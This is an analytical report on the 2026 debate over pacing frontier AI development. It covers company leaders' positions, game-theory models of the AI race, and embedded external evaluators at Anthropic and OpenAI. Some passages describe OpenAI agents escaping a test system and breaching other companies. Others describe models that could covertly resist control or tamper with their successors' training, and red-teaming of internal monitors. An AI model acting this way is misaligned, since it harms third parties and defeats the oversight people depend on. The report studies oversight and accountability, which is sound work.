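Amodei said the steps did not have to happen strictly in order, but by his own reasoning the second depends on the third. Berkowitz quotes his warning that democracies acting alone can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their rivals in authoritarian countries, above all China. If American companies slowed by more than that, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them.

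The second step can therefore gain no more time than the American lead. If that lead were eight months, democracies acting alone could not provide an extra year. The lead may be short. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and modify, had reached frontier-level performance by the end of July. One strong model does not prove that Chinese developers can keep up, and Amodei also wanted tighter controls on the chips that help them do so. Still, the extra year or two he hoped for probably requires an agreement with China, which no company can make.

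### What the endorsers accepted

Musk quoted the essay on X within about an hour and wrote "Dario is right". He had supported a pause in 2023, but his company was absent from the July petition. He may have been agreeing with the whole plan or only with the warning, and the post did not commit SpaceX to anything.

Hassabis was more guarded. He wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details "need working through". In July he had proposed an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, to test models before release, with voluntary reviews that might later become binding. His programme therefore already included outside checks, but not a limit on the speed of development. His September post did not propose such a limit or promise anything on behalf of Google DeepMind.

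Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, also counts Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, among those who said yes.

Altman accepted more of the plan than the other leaders did. In his first post, which the blogger Manton Reece reproduced the same day, he called employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same. The day before, he had told Fortune in an interview that he didn't think OpenAI could "push much further on capabilities" without more progress on alignment and on understanding what its models were doing. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Altman also expected the leaders of the main companies to meet and agree on a plan. In the same interview, he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Postponing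 the sale was a real sacrifice for the company and its investors, but it didn't require OpenAI to postpone a model.

Altman published a longer statement overnight on 13–14 September. He wrote that pacing is not stopping and accepted that it would have downsides. He thought it was still worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing more capable AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

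Altman also welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law "to begin the work". In July, he had wanted the government to control both the tools for pacing and the decisions about it. His new position is compatible with Amodei's view that some agreements between rivals would need the government's help, because Altman was describing what one company could do alone. Competition law doesn't stop a company from being careful with its own models.

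The most concrete part of the statement was about safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a specific system or training run is acceptably safe. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow AI down*, explains that OpenAI now writes one before any training run that it expects to "significantly increase capability". Altman said the industry's older safety policies had focused mainly on releasing finished models and did not cover development. The July agents had escaped from a test system inside OpenAI, so a check only before release would have been too late.

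A safety case could slow development because a training run would not start unless the company could write a convincing one. But OpenAI writes the case itself and also predicts which runs will increase capability enough to need one. Unless somebody outside the company can reject a weak case, the safeguard depends on the people who want to start the run.

### Doubts about their motives

David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, it would show that the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour) or an election stunt. Altman accepted the challenge in principle a day later, saying that OpenAI would not wait, but his promise was about safety procedures and included no figure for the pace of development.

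The technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) allowed in *Frontier Overhangs* that the calls might be sincere, but argued that a slower pace would also suit the leading companies strategically, because it would give them time to reduce the "overhangs" that rapid advances in their models had created. In this field, an overhang is usually a gap between a model's capability and something that lags behind it, such as customers' ability to use the model. If Thompson is right, the leaders may find it easy to keep their promise for a while, and their behaviour in that period will reveal little about what they would do once slowing down went against their companies' interests.

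Dave Karpf, who has written about technology executives' manifestos for years, believes that Amodei means what he writes. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Amodei's concern comes second to commercial ambition, because Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". He thinks that every proposal benefits Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He also objects that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, and points out that the banking supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent are there only because the government requires them.

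Karpf overstates the point about self-regulation, because Amodei asked governments to make the first step compulsory and said that parts of the second would need their support. Karpf's point about who would be in charge is stronger, because the companies will write the standards and choose the evaluators until a government acts. The comparison with OpenAI is also uncomfortable for Anthropic, because Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale, citing safety, while Anthropic continued to prepare its own.

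### The leaders who refused

Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown a few days after the essay appeared, but he wrote on X that every AI company has a duty, and good reason, to go no faster than safe training allows. He said each company can take its own steps to ensure this. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he gave the example of Meta holding back its Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he added.

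Zuckerberg's argument relied on customers and courts. He wrote that "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", as quoted by Kitson (2026) in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, and that companies face significant legal liability if their models cause harm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, put him closer to Huang than to Amodei. Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown, but later in the month he said that AI companies could pause development over safety concerns and that demand would push them to make their products safe, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

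The argument works well for products that fail their own users, because an assistant that ignores instructions or deletes its owner's files will lose customers. It works less well for harm to other people. The July attacks hit other companies during a test, before customers had any say. Liability is meant to cover such cases, but it applies after the damage is done, and no company could pay for a disaster on the scale Amodei described.

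Zuckerberg also proposed that companies commit "the significant majority of compute", meaning computing power, to serving people rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement. This proposal deserves more attention than it received. An auditor could in principle measure how a company divides its computing power, so the commitment is easier to check than a promise to go slower than the company otherwise would have. It also suits Meta, which has billions of users to serve. But it limits only the share of computing power spent on self-improvement, so a company that doubled its computing power could double that work without breaking the commitment.

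Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the world's largest chipmaker, had already dissented two days before Amodei's essay, according to Parekh. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him as saying that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* reports that he repeated the advice on 18 September, after the endorsements. He qualified it by saying that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*.

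Huang's tone changed over these weeks. In August he said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control, and in September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Days later he told the journalist Ezra Klein that companies unable to control their models should not ship them, and he supported using auditors. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) also reports that he called Geoffrey Hinton's warnings irresponsible.

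Huang consistently puts the duty on the company that has lost control and sees no reason for its competitors to slow down with it, as an engineer might say of a carmaker with faulty brakes. His view is weak where it draws the line at shipping, because OpenAI had not shipped anything when its agents escaped. His estimate of zero is also hard to defend, since even a very unlikely event has some probability. Nvidia sells more chips when AI companies build faster, so he has an interest in the outcome, but so does everyone who disagrees with him.

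He and Zuckerberg also fear that concentrated control over AI would weaken America and empower a small group of gatekeepers, according to *AI's manifesto war*. Amodei's plan could increase that concentration through common standards agreed by a few leading companies, particularly if smaller developers could not afford to comply. Amodei worries more that dangerous capabilities will spread before anyone can contain them. Both could happen, and evidence about the speed of AI progress does not show which is worse.

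### How slow is "slow"?

The day after the endorsements, Berkowitz wrote that it was not yet clear whether the leaders agreed on what "slow" meant. Oreskovic also found it unclear whether a pact would involve a complete moratorium on some work or only a slowdown, and how anyone would monitor the companies that joined.

In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had already defined pacing more exactly, as moderating when AIs "above a specified capability level" are developed within a given jurisdiction. To apply that definition, a government or a group of companies has to name a capability level, a time and a place. Amodei's summary of his plan covers only part of this.

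| What a measurable slowdown needs | What Amodei offered |
|---|---|
| A level of capability | "Critical levels", with no test for them |
| A target rate or date | The hope of "an extra year or two" |
| A place | Democratic countries, then the world if possible |
| An end | None |
| Someone to check | Embedded evaluators |

The phrase "an extra year or two" does not set a rate of progress, because the rate depends on how far away the critical level is. Suppose that level is the ability to take over the internet, which Amodei thought might be six to twelve months off. With one extra year, models would reach it in 18 to 24 months, so they would have to improve at a third to a half of their unslowed speed. Two extra years would cut the speed to between a fifth and a third. If the critical level were three years away, one extra year would cut the speed by only a quarter. A company could defend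 any of these rates as what Amodei asked for. He also wrote that progress "will still seem fast", so the public could not expect to notice the difference.

The best reply is that a fixed speed would be the wrong target. Amodei defined pacing as taking adequate time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators to confirm it. On that view, the pace should depend on the results of safety work. A harmless improvement could go ahead at once, while a dangerous one might have to wait for years, so a single speed would be too strict for the first and too lax for the second. Altman's safety cases apply the same idea to individual training runs. The idea also explains why there is no end date, since nobody knows when alignment research will catch up.

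That is a good reason not to set a speed, but it leaves the word "adequate" vague. Two honest companies could look at the same test results and disagree about whether they had taken enough time, and a dishonest one could always say that it had. Evaluators can report such a disagreement, but resolving it requires an agreed standard and someone with the authority to apply it. The leaders had settled neither in September. By the end of November, Amodei had suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help improve its successors.

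## Why the leaders call restraint a shared responsibility

Amodei's plan depends on an argument that people at the leading AI companies had been making in parts all year. The argument is that an AI catastrophe would harm everyone, including careful companies, while the rewards for speed go to the fastest company. A company that slows down alone gives up its lead, but the danger remains because its rivals carry on, so the companies must slow down together.

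Amodei wrote that it was "incumbent on every frontier AI company" to act as if OpenAI's July security incident had happened to them. He also warned that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom". Axios reported that the July petition's signatories blamed "intense competitive pressure". One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Lehane stated OpenAI's official view in September: "No company, industry, or government can meet this challenge alone."

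At the World Economic Forum in January, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but thought a mutual slowdown would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take this exchange to mean that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

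The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the danger remains when one company slows down, because that company at least stops adding to it. How much this helps depends on how much danger each company adds and how the others respond.

### A two-company game

Suppose two companies each choose whether to pace their AI development or race. Winning is worth 10 points to a company, a tie 6 and falling behind 2. A catastrophe takes 100 points from each, so each company's expected payoff is its prize minus 100 times the chance of catastrophe. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The table shows two versions that differ only in how risky racing is.

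| What the companies do | Prize | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 6 each | 2% risk: 4 each | 2% risk: 4 each |
| One races | 10 for the racer, 2 for the other | 5% risk: 5 and −3 | 8% risk: 2 and −6 |
| Both race | 6 each | 8% risk: −2 each | 10% risk: −4 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival paces, the company gets 5 by racing and 4 by pacing. If the rival races, the company gets −2 by racing and −3 by pacing. Both companies therefore race and get −2 each, although each would have gotten 4 if both had paced.

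The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. Here a company's best choice depends on what its rival does. If the rival paces, pacing brings 4 and racing brings 2. If the rival races, pacing brings −6 and racing brings −4. A company will therefore pace if it trusts its rival to pace, which with these payoffs means thinking the rival is more likely to pace than to race.

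The two games differ in how much danger a single racer adds. Beating a pacing rival instead of tying with it is worth 4 points, so racing is tempting as long as it adds less than four percentage points to the risk. A single racer adds three percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and six in the stag hunt. The risk when everyone races is similar in both, at 8% and 10%. A leader could sincerely believe that AI is very dangerous and still gain by racing, if one more racer added little to the risk.

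Verification, meaning a reliable way to see whether the rival is pacing, is enough in the stag hunt, because a company that can see its rival pacing has no reason to race. It isn't enough in the prisoner's dilemma, where a company that knows its rival is pacing still does better by racing, so a breach has to have consequences. A penalty worth more than one point would make pacing the better choice whatever the rival did. The rival could also retaliate by racing. If it did so early enough to leave both companies with −2, a company would expect to lose by cheating if its chance of being caught was more than one in seven.

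Axios called the companies' situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. It assumes that nothing happens if nobody builds superintelligence. Being the only builder is then better than nobody building it only if the chance of doom is below W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from doom. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more, so the essay concludes that an agreement is possible by the leaders' own estimates, and that "the hard part is verification and assurance".

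That argument works well for a complete stop but less well for pacing. Companies that pace keep developing AI, so some danger remains, and the relevant question is how much racing adds to it. An overall estimate of doom doesn't answer that. The answers Hassabis and Amodei gave in January don't either, because a company in either game would prefer that everyone paused. To answer it, they would have to say what they would do after their rivals had already stopped.

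### What formal models find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

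If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or full safety if that figure is above 1. Here *n* is the number of teams and *e* is their enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival succeeding and 1 if it minds that as much as a disaster. More teams or more enmity reduces safety. When μ is 2 and *e* is 1, two teams take full precautions, but five teams run a 60% chance of disaster.

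For the same two teams, the calculated risk rises as they know more about capabilities. It is zero when they know nothing, 33% when each knows only its own capability, and about 42% when both capabilities are public. The leader cuts precautions if it learns that its rival is close behind. Halving the enmity between the teams lowers the last figure to about 23%, which is one reason Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust and merging teams.

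Later work narrows this result, which might seem to count against letting outsiders see what AI companies are doing. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* shows that public information can also make a race less intense, because rivals who discover that they are far apart have less reason to compete. Public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely. The teams in the 2013 model also cannot respond to each other's moves, whereas verification is mainly meant to let a rival respond to a breach. An evaluator could also confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed pace without publishing how capable its unreleased models were.

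#### When pacing can hold without a government

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) took up Amodei's proposal by asking when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. In their model, each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* within that range. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

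The answer depends on the hazard of racing (λ), a single rate that sums up the risk firms would face if they raced from the point where capability and safety are level. It also depends on how fast a firm's profits grow with its own capability (α) and shrink as its rival advances (β).

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), lasting restraint cannot hold, because either firm would gain by racing.
- If λ is between that figure and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing can be stable. The outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, as in the stag hunt.
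- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, so alignment work makes a slowdown easier to sustain as well as making AI safer. But the firms have to start early enough. If the leading firm's AI is already far ahead of safety, the firm keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

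A company that slows down alone can also lose fairly little. In one of their examples from the middle range, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up and then resumes racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. The parameters are invented, so the figure doesn't estimate how much Anthropic or OpenAI would lose by pausing, but it shows that a slowdown can be unprofitable without being ruinous.

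Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company can keep a stronger model to itself for months and build a lead before its rival can react. In the middle range, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten that delay, which is a better argument for Amodei's first step than any general appeal to openness.

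Their July paper describes a different difficulty. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has decided to stop, they may both race until disaster. Better monitoring tempts a firm to stop second, after its rival has confirmed that it has stopped. Anthropic similarly made its June statement conditional on its rivals, saying it expected to join a slowdown if the others verifiably slowed down. Every company could make the same offer in good faith, and none would slow down first.

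Trust then matters as much as monitoring. Both firms race to disaster if each strongly suspects that the other would never stop, but they almost certainly avoid it if they trust each other a great deal. At levels of trust in between, either outcome is possible. Faster monitoring may do harm there at first, by reducing the downside of waiting to see what happens, until it is fast enough to make stopping safe.

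#### More companies, and countries

Frontier development involves more than two companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. The firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and the more firms there are, the larger the share that goes to speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to harm it more than help it. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

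This supports the leaders' account of the pressure they are under. But in the same model, a company also has a reason to slow down first. If it can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its rivals should slow down in response, and all of them may end up better off. A plan that a company can drop at any time is unlikely to be a credible commitment.

Similar problems appear in models of rival countries. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) found that a mutual ban on superintelligence can serve both countries' interests if the countries think losing control would be bad enough. Two of these researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The team also found cases in which the leading country pauses and the other sees a chance to overtake it. The same could happen between companies. A company that is behind can endorse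 a slowdown and give up little if it expects mainly the leader to slow down. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that a pause becomes harder to maintain as computing power grows, because a secret project could more quickly reach the level at which others stopped, leaving them less time to respond.

#### Evidence from people

There is much less evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simplified race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more right away, but raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, to at most 10%, 60% or 90%.

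Players made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Falling behind seemed to have the same effect, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

The experiment makes it more plausible that people copy a rival's recklessness even when the danger is high. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, because the players were not running companies and the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the leaders' argument is about a danger that everyone shares. Fernández Domingos and Han's analyses of opponents' behaviour were also exploratory, and they did them after the data had failed to support their original hypotheses.

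The formal models are also limited because their players usually agree on how great the danger is, while the leaders disagree. A chief executive who put the risk at zero, as Huang did in September, would race in all of these games, however good the monitoring was. Trust would not restrain that company, though penalties might.

### Sacks's challenge

David Sacks thinks the companies can slow down whenever they like. He was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and now chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. In a post on 12 September, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they are the frontier, and that "the easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for them to "agree not to build it". According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he also accused them of seeking relief from competition law to "form a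 cartel", and said that a system of official approval should not replace product liability.

Sacks had attacked the idea of official approval before. Kahn (2026) reported the jibe in August in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (the DMV is the US office that issues driving licences and is known for slow bureaucracy). Sacks also thinks people are too frightened of AI, and told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). So he may not care much whether anyone takes up his dare, though that doesn't make it a bad one.

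In an interview summarised by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, he called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly, ahead of everyone else in market share, revenue growth and model capability. If he is right, his case is stronger, because only two companies would need to start a slowdown and the rest would need time to catch up. The time gained would depend on how far behind the others are, including those in China.

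But two companies are enough for a prisoner's dilemma. Sacks also asks them to "agree", and an agreement between the two leading competitors is a form of coordination, which may need the legal relief he refuses. If he meant that each should decide for itself, he has to explain why the one that slowed down would not lose to the other.

In one version of the game, a leader doesn't have to wait for his rival to pace. If the risk were 2% when both companies paced, 7% when one raced and 12% when both raced, pacing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, because each company's racing would add more danger than its gains were worth. The companies would not need an agreement, verification or government involvement. The more danger a company believes its own racing adds, the closer it comes to this case and the harder it is to justify waiting for others.

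Sacks, like Zuckerberg, relies on liability to keep companies careful. Liability does little to change these games, because a company already expects to lose 100 points in a catastrophe, and damages it could never pay would not add to that loss.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer an explanation that falls between public spirit and regulatory capture. A company might want rules for the whole industry because they would let it spend more on safety without falling behind. That motive would be self-interested, but the danger could still be real. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's parliament that the chief executives sometimes exaggerate but are frightened of what they are building. He said they want something "to step in and defuse the race" but generally don't believe anyone can.

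### Shared responsibility as an excuse

Other critics accept that the danger is real but object to how the companies use the argument. If each company says a rival would build superintelligence anyway, they can all keep building it. Mowshowitz made this complaint about Amodei's January essay, which he thought affirmed a commitment to racing on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. When Coxon left Anthropic in September, he said the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed about the danger but believed the company was "trying its best", Axios reported. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

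Some of the companies' harshest critics accept that no one company can remove the danger. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if OpenAI closed, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or someone else would cause the disaster instead. It adds that Altman could not close OpenAI anyway, because the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him. The essay calls for a globally coordinated halt rather than letting companies continue until they can agree among themselves. It says their executives are probably not honest enough to make deals with.

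The companies' best reply is that they have sometimes acted without waiting for one another. OpenAI paused some training after the July incident, and Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators before any rival had agreed to them. OpenAI quickly promised to do the same, a small example of the pattern the Chicago model predicts, in which one company commits and another follows.

These steps refute the charge that the companies do nothing on their own, but they don't show that either company would give up its lead. A company that thought coordination was the only answer would commit a lot of money and many senior staff to achieving it, and outsiders could ask it to disclose how much.

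The argument for acting together also applies to fewer dangers than the leaders sometimes suggest. It holds for dangers that one company cannot remove, such as a race to automate AI research that rivals would continue without it. But in the July incident, OpenAI's agents escaped from its own test system, which OpenAI could have prevented whatever its rivals were doing. If every company acted as though the incident had happened to it, as Amodei asked, each would check its own containment and stop its own training where it found the same weakness, and none would need an agreement to do so.

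## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

When a company promises to slow down or to check its own containment, its rivals and the public mostly have to take its word that it has kept the promise. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators to address this problem.

Outside testing of AI models was already common, but testers often received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, explains why that is too late in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo points out that the July incident arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do serious harm while only the company's staff were using it, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use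 of a model, and testers can't learn about those procedures by testing the model alone.

A slowdown is hard to check if outside testers see only finished models, because they can't tell when the company started training the next one or whether it has been using a stronger model privately for months.

Some companies had given outsiders short-term access before September. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, and another later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety group. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new weaknesses. Google and Meta therefore have some experience of outside scrutiny, but a month-long study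 is much less than continuing access. Neither Musk nor Hassabis promised embedded evaluators when he endorsed Amodei's plan.

### Who gets in and what they may see

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack new models to find their flaws, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

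The more important announcement, on 15 October, was Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which gives a six-member team from METR employee-like access. The team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. It can use almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish. It is also working with SecureBio and is in early talks with Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents breached in July.

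OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with its own agreed scope.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six people | Anthropic | Risks from models and from automated research | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Accenture | Anthropic | New models, their alignment and their safeguards | Less access than METR |
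| Apollo Research, six people for four months | OpenAI | Whether models covertly resist control, and whether anyone would notice | Needs OpenAI's involvement to talk to staff outside an approved list |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase |
| Transluce, six weeks | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
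| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR can choose its own priorities within the training run, and it will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It can examine checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, to see when an unwanted behavior first appeared. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to raw chains of thought, records of earlier tests and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. Transluce can request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

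In September, however, Altman had promised "employee-like access", and Transluce states that its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

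Such limits matter because an evaluator can request only what it knows about, and newcomers to an office learn much of what they know by overhearing what worries their colleagues. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's decision to admit credible outsiders when nobody was forcing it to, but insisted that the company had not done what Altman promised.

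Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of the arrangement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. One of the questions in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether models try to undermine their controls while OpenAI's staff are using the models. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo can't answer that question because it isn't allowed to examine the relevant evidence.

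Companies have a reason to be careful about whom they admit. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds the secrets of several frontier companies is an obvious target. That risk justifies the background checks and company-owned computers in OpenAI's terms for Transluce, but it is a weaker reason for restricting conversations with employees.

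### What they may publish

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions. Anthropic described this right as narrow, but the first major report after the announcement suggests that the company can still use it to remove a great deal.

That report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's contribution to research accounted for most of the acceleration. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed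 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

METR could at least disclose that this had happened, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust. They still can't check whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly, which matters because METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

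Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster. This reason has some merit, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would work against slowing the industry down. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. The company's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), declined to give the committee either the full report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Anthropic's reason is less convincing when applied to a legislative committee, which isn't a rival developer. White's letter did not offer to let the committee's members read the evidence in confidence.

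Even so, the public learned something from METR's access that it would not otherwise have known. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR could read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company added that the speed-up might plausibly be above two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but it left readers thinking that Anthropic was more confident, and perhaps further from the threshold, than it was.

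OpenAI's terms are stricter in some respects. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask to delay publication. Apollo and Transluce may both explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

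The most serious restriction is that Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but can publish results only on models that OpenAI has released. If a company were secretly racing, its strongest systems would be unreleased. A complete version of the results goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, so OpenAI's leaders will not be the only people to see what is left out. But OpenAI's rivals would not learn from it whether OpenAI was keeping a promise to them.

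### What happens after a bad finding

None of the published terms requires a company to act on what an evaluator finds. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI has said can delay a release. This gives Transluce a way to raise a serious warning, but people inside OpenAI still decide whether to act on it.

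The clearest effect of a published review so far has been on a company's written case for a model's safety. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the reasoning. It found that a staff survey central to the argument was too small and badly framed, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also hadn't considered that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version to reflect changes the two had discussed. Customers were already using Opus 4.6 by the time of the review.

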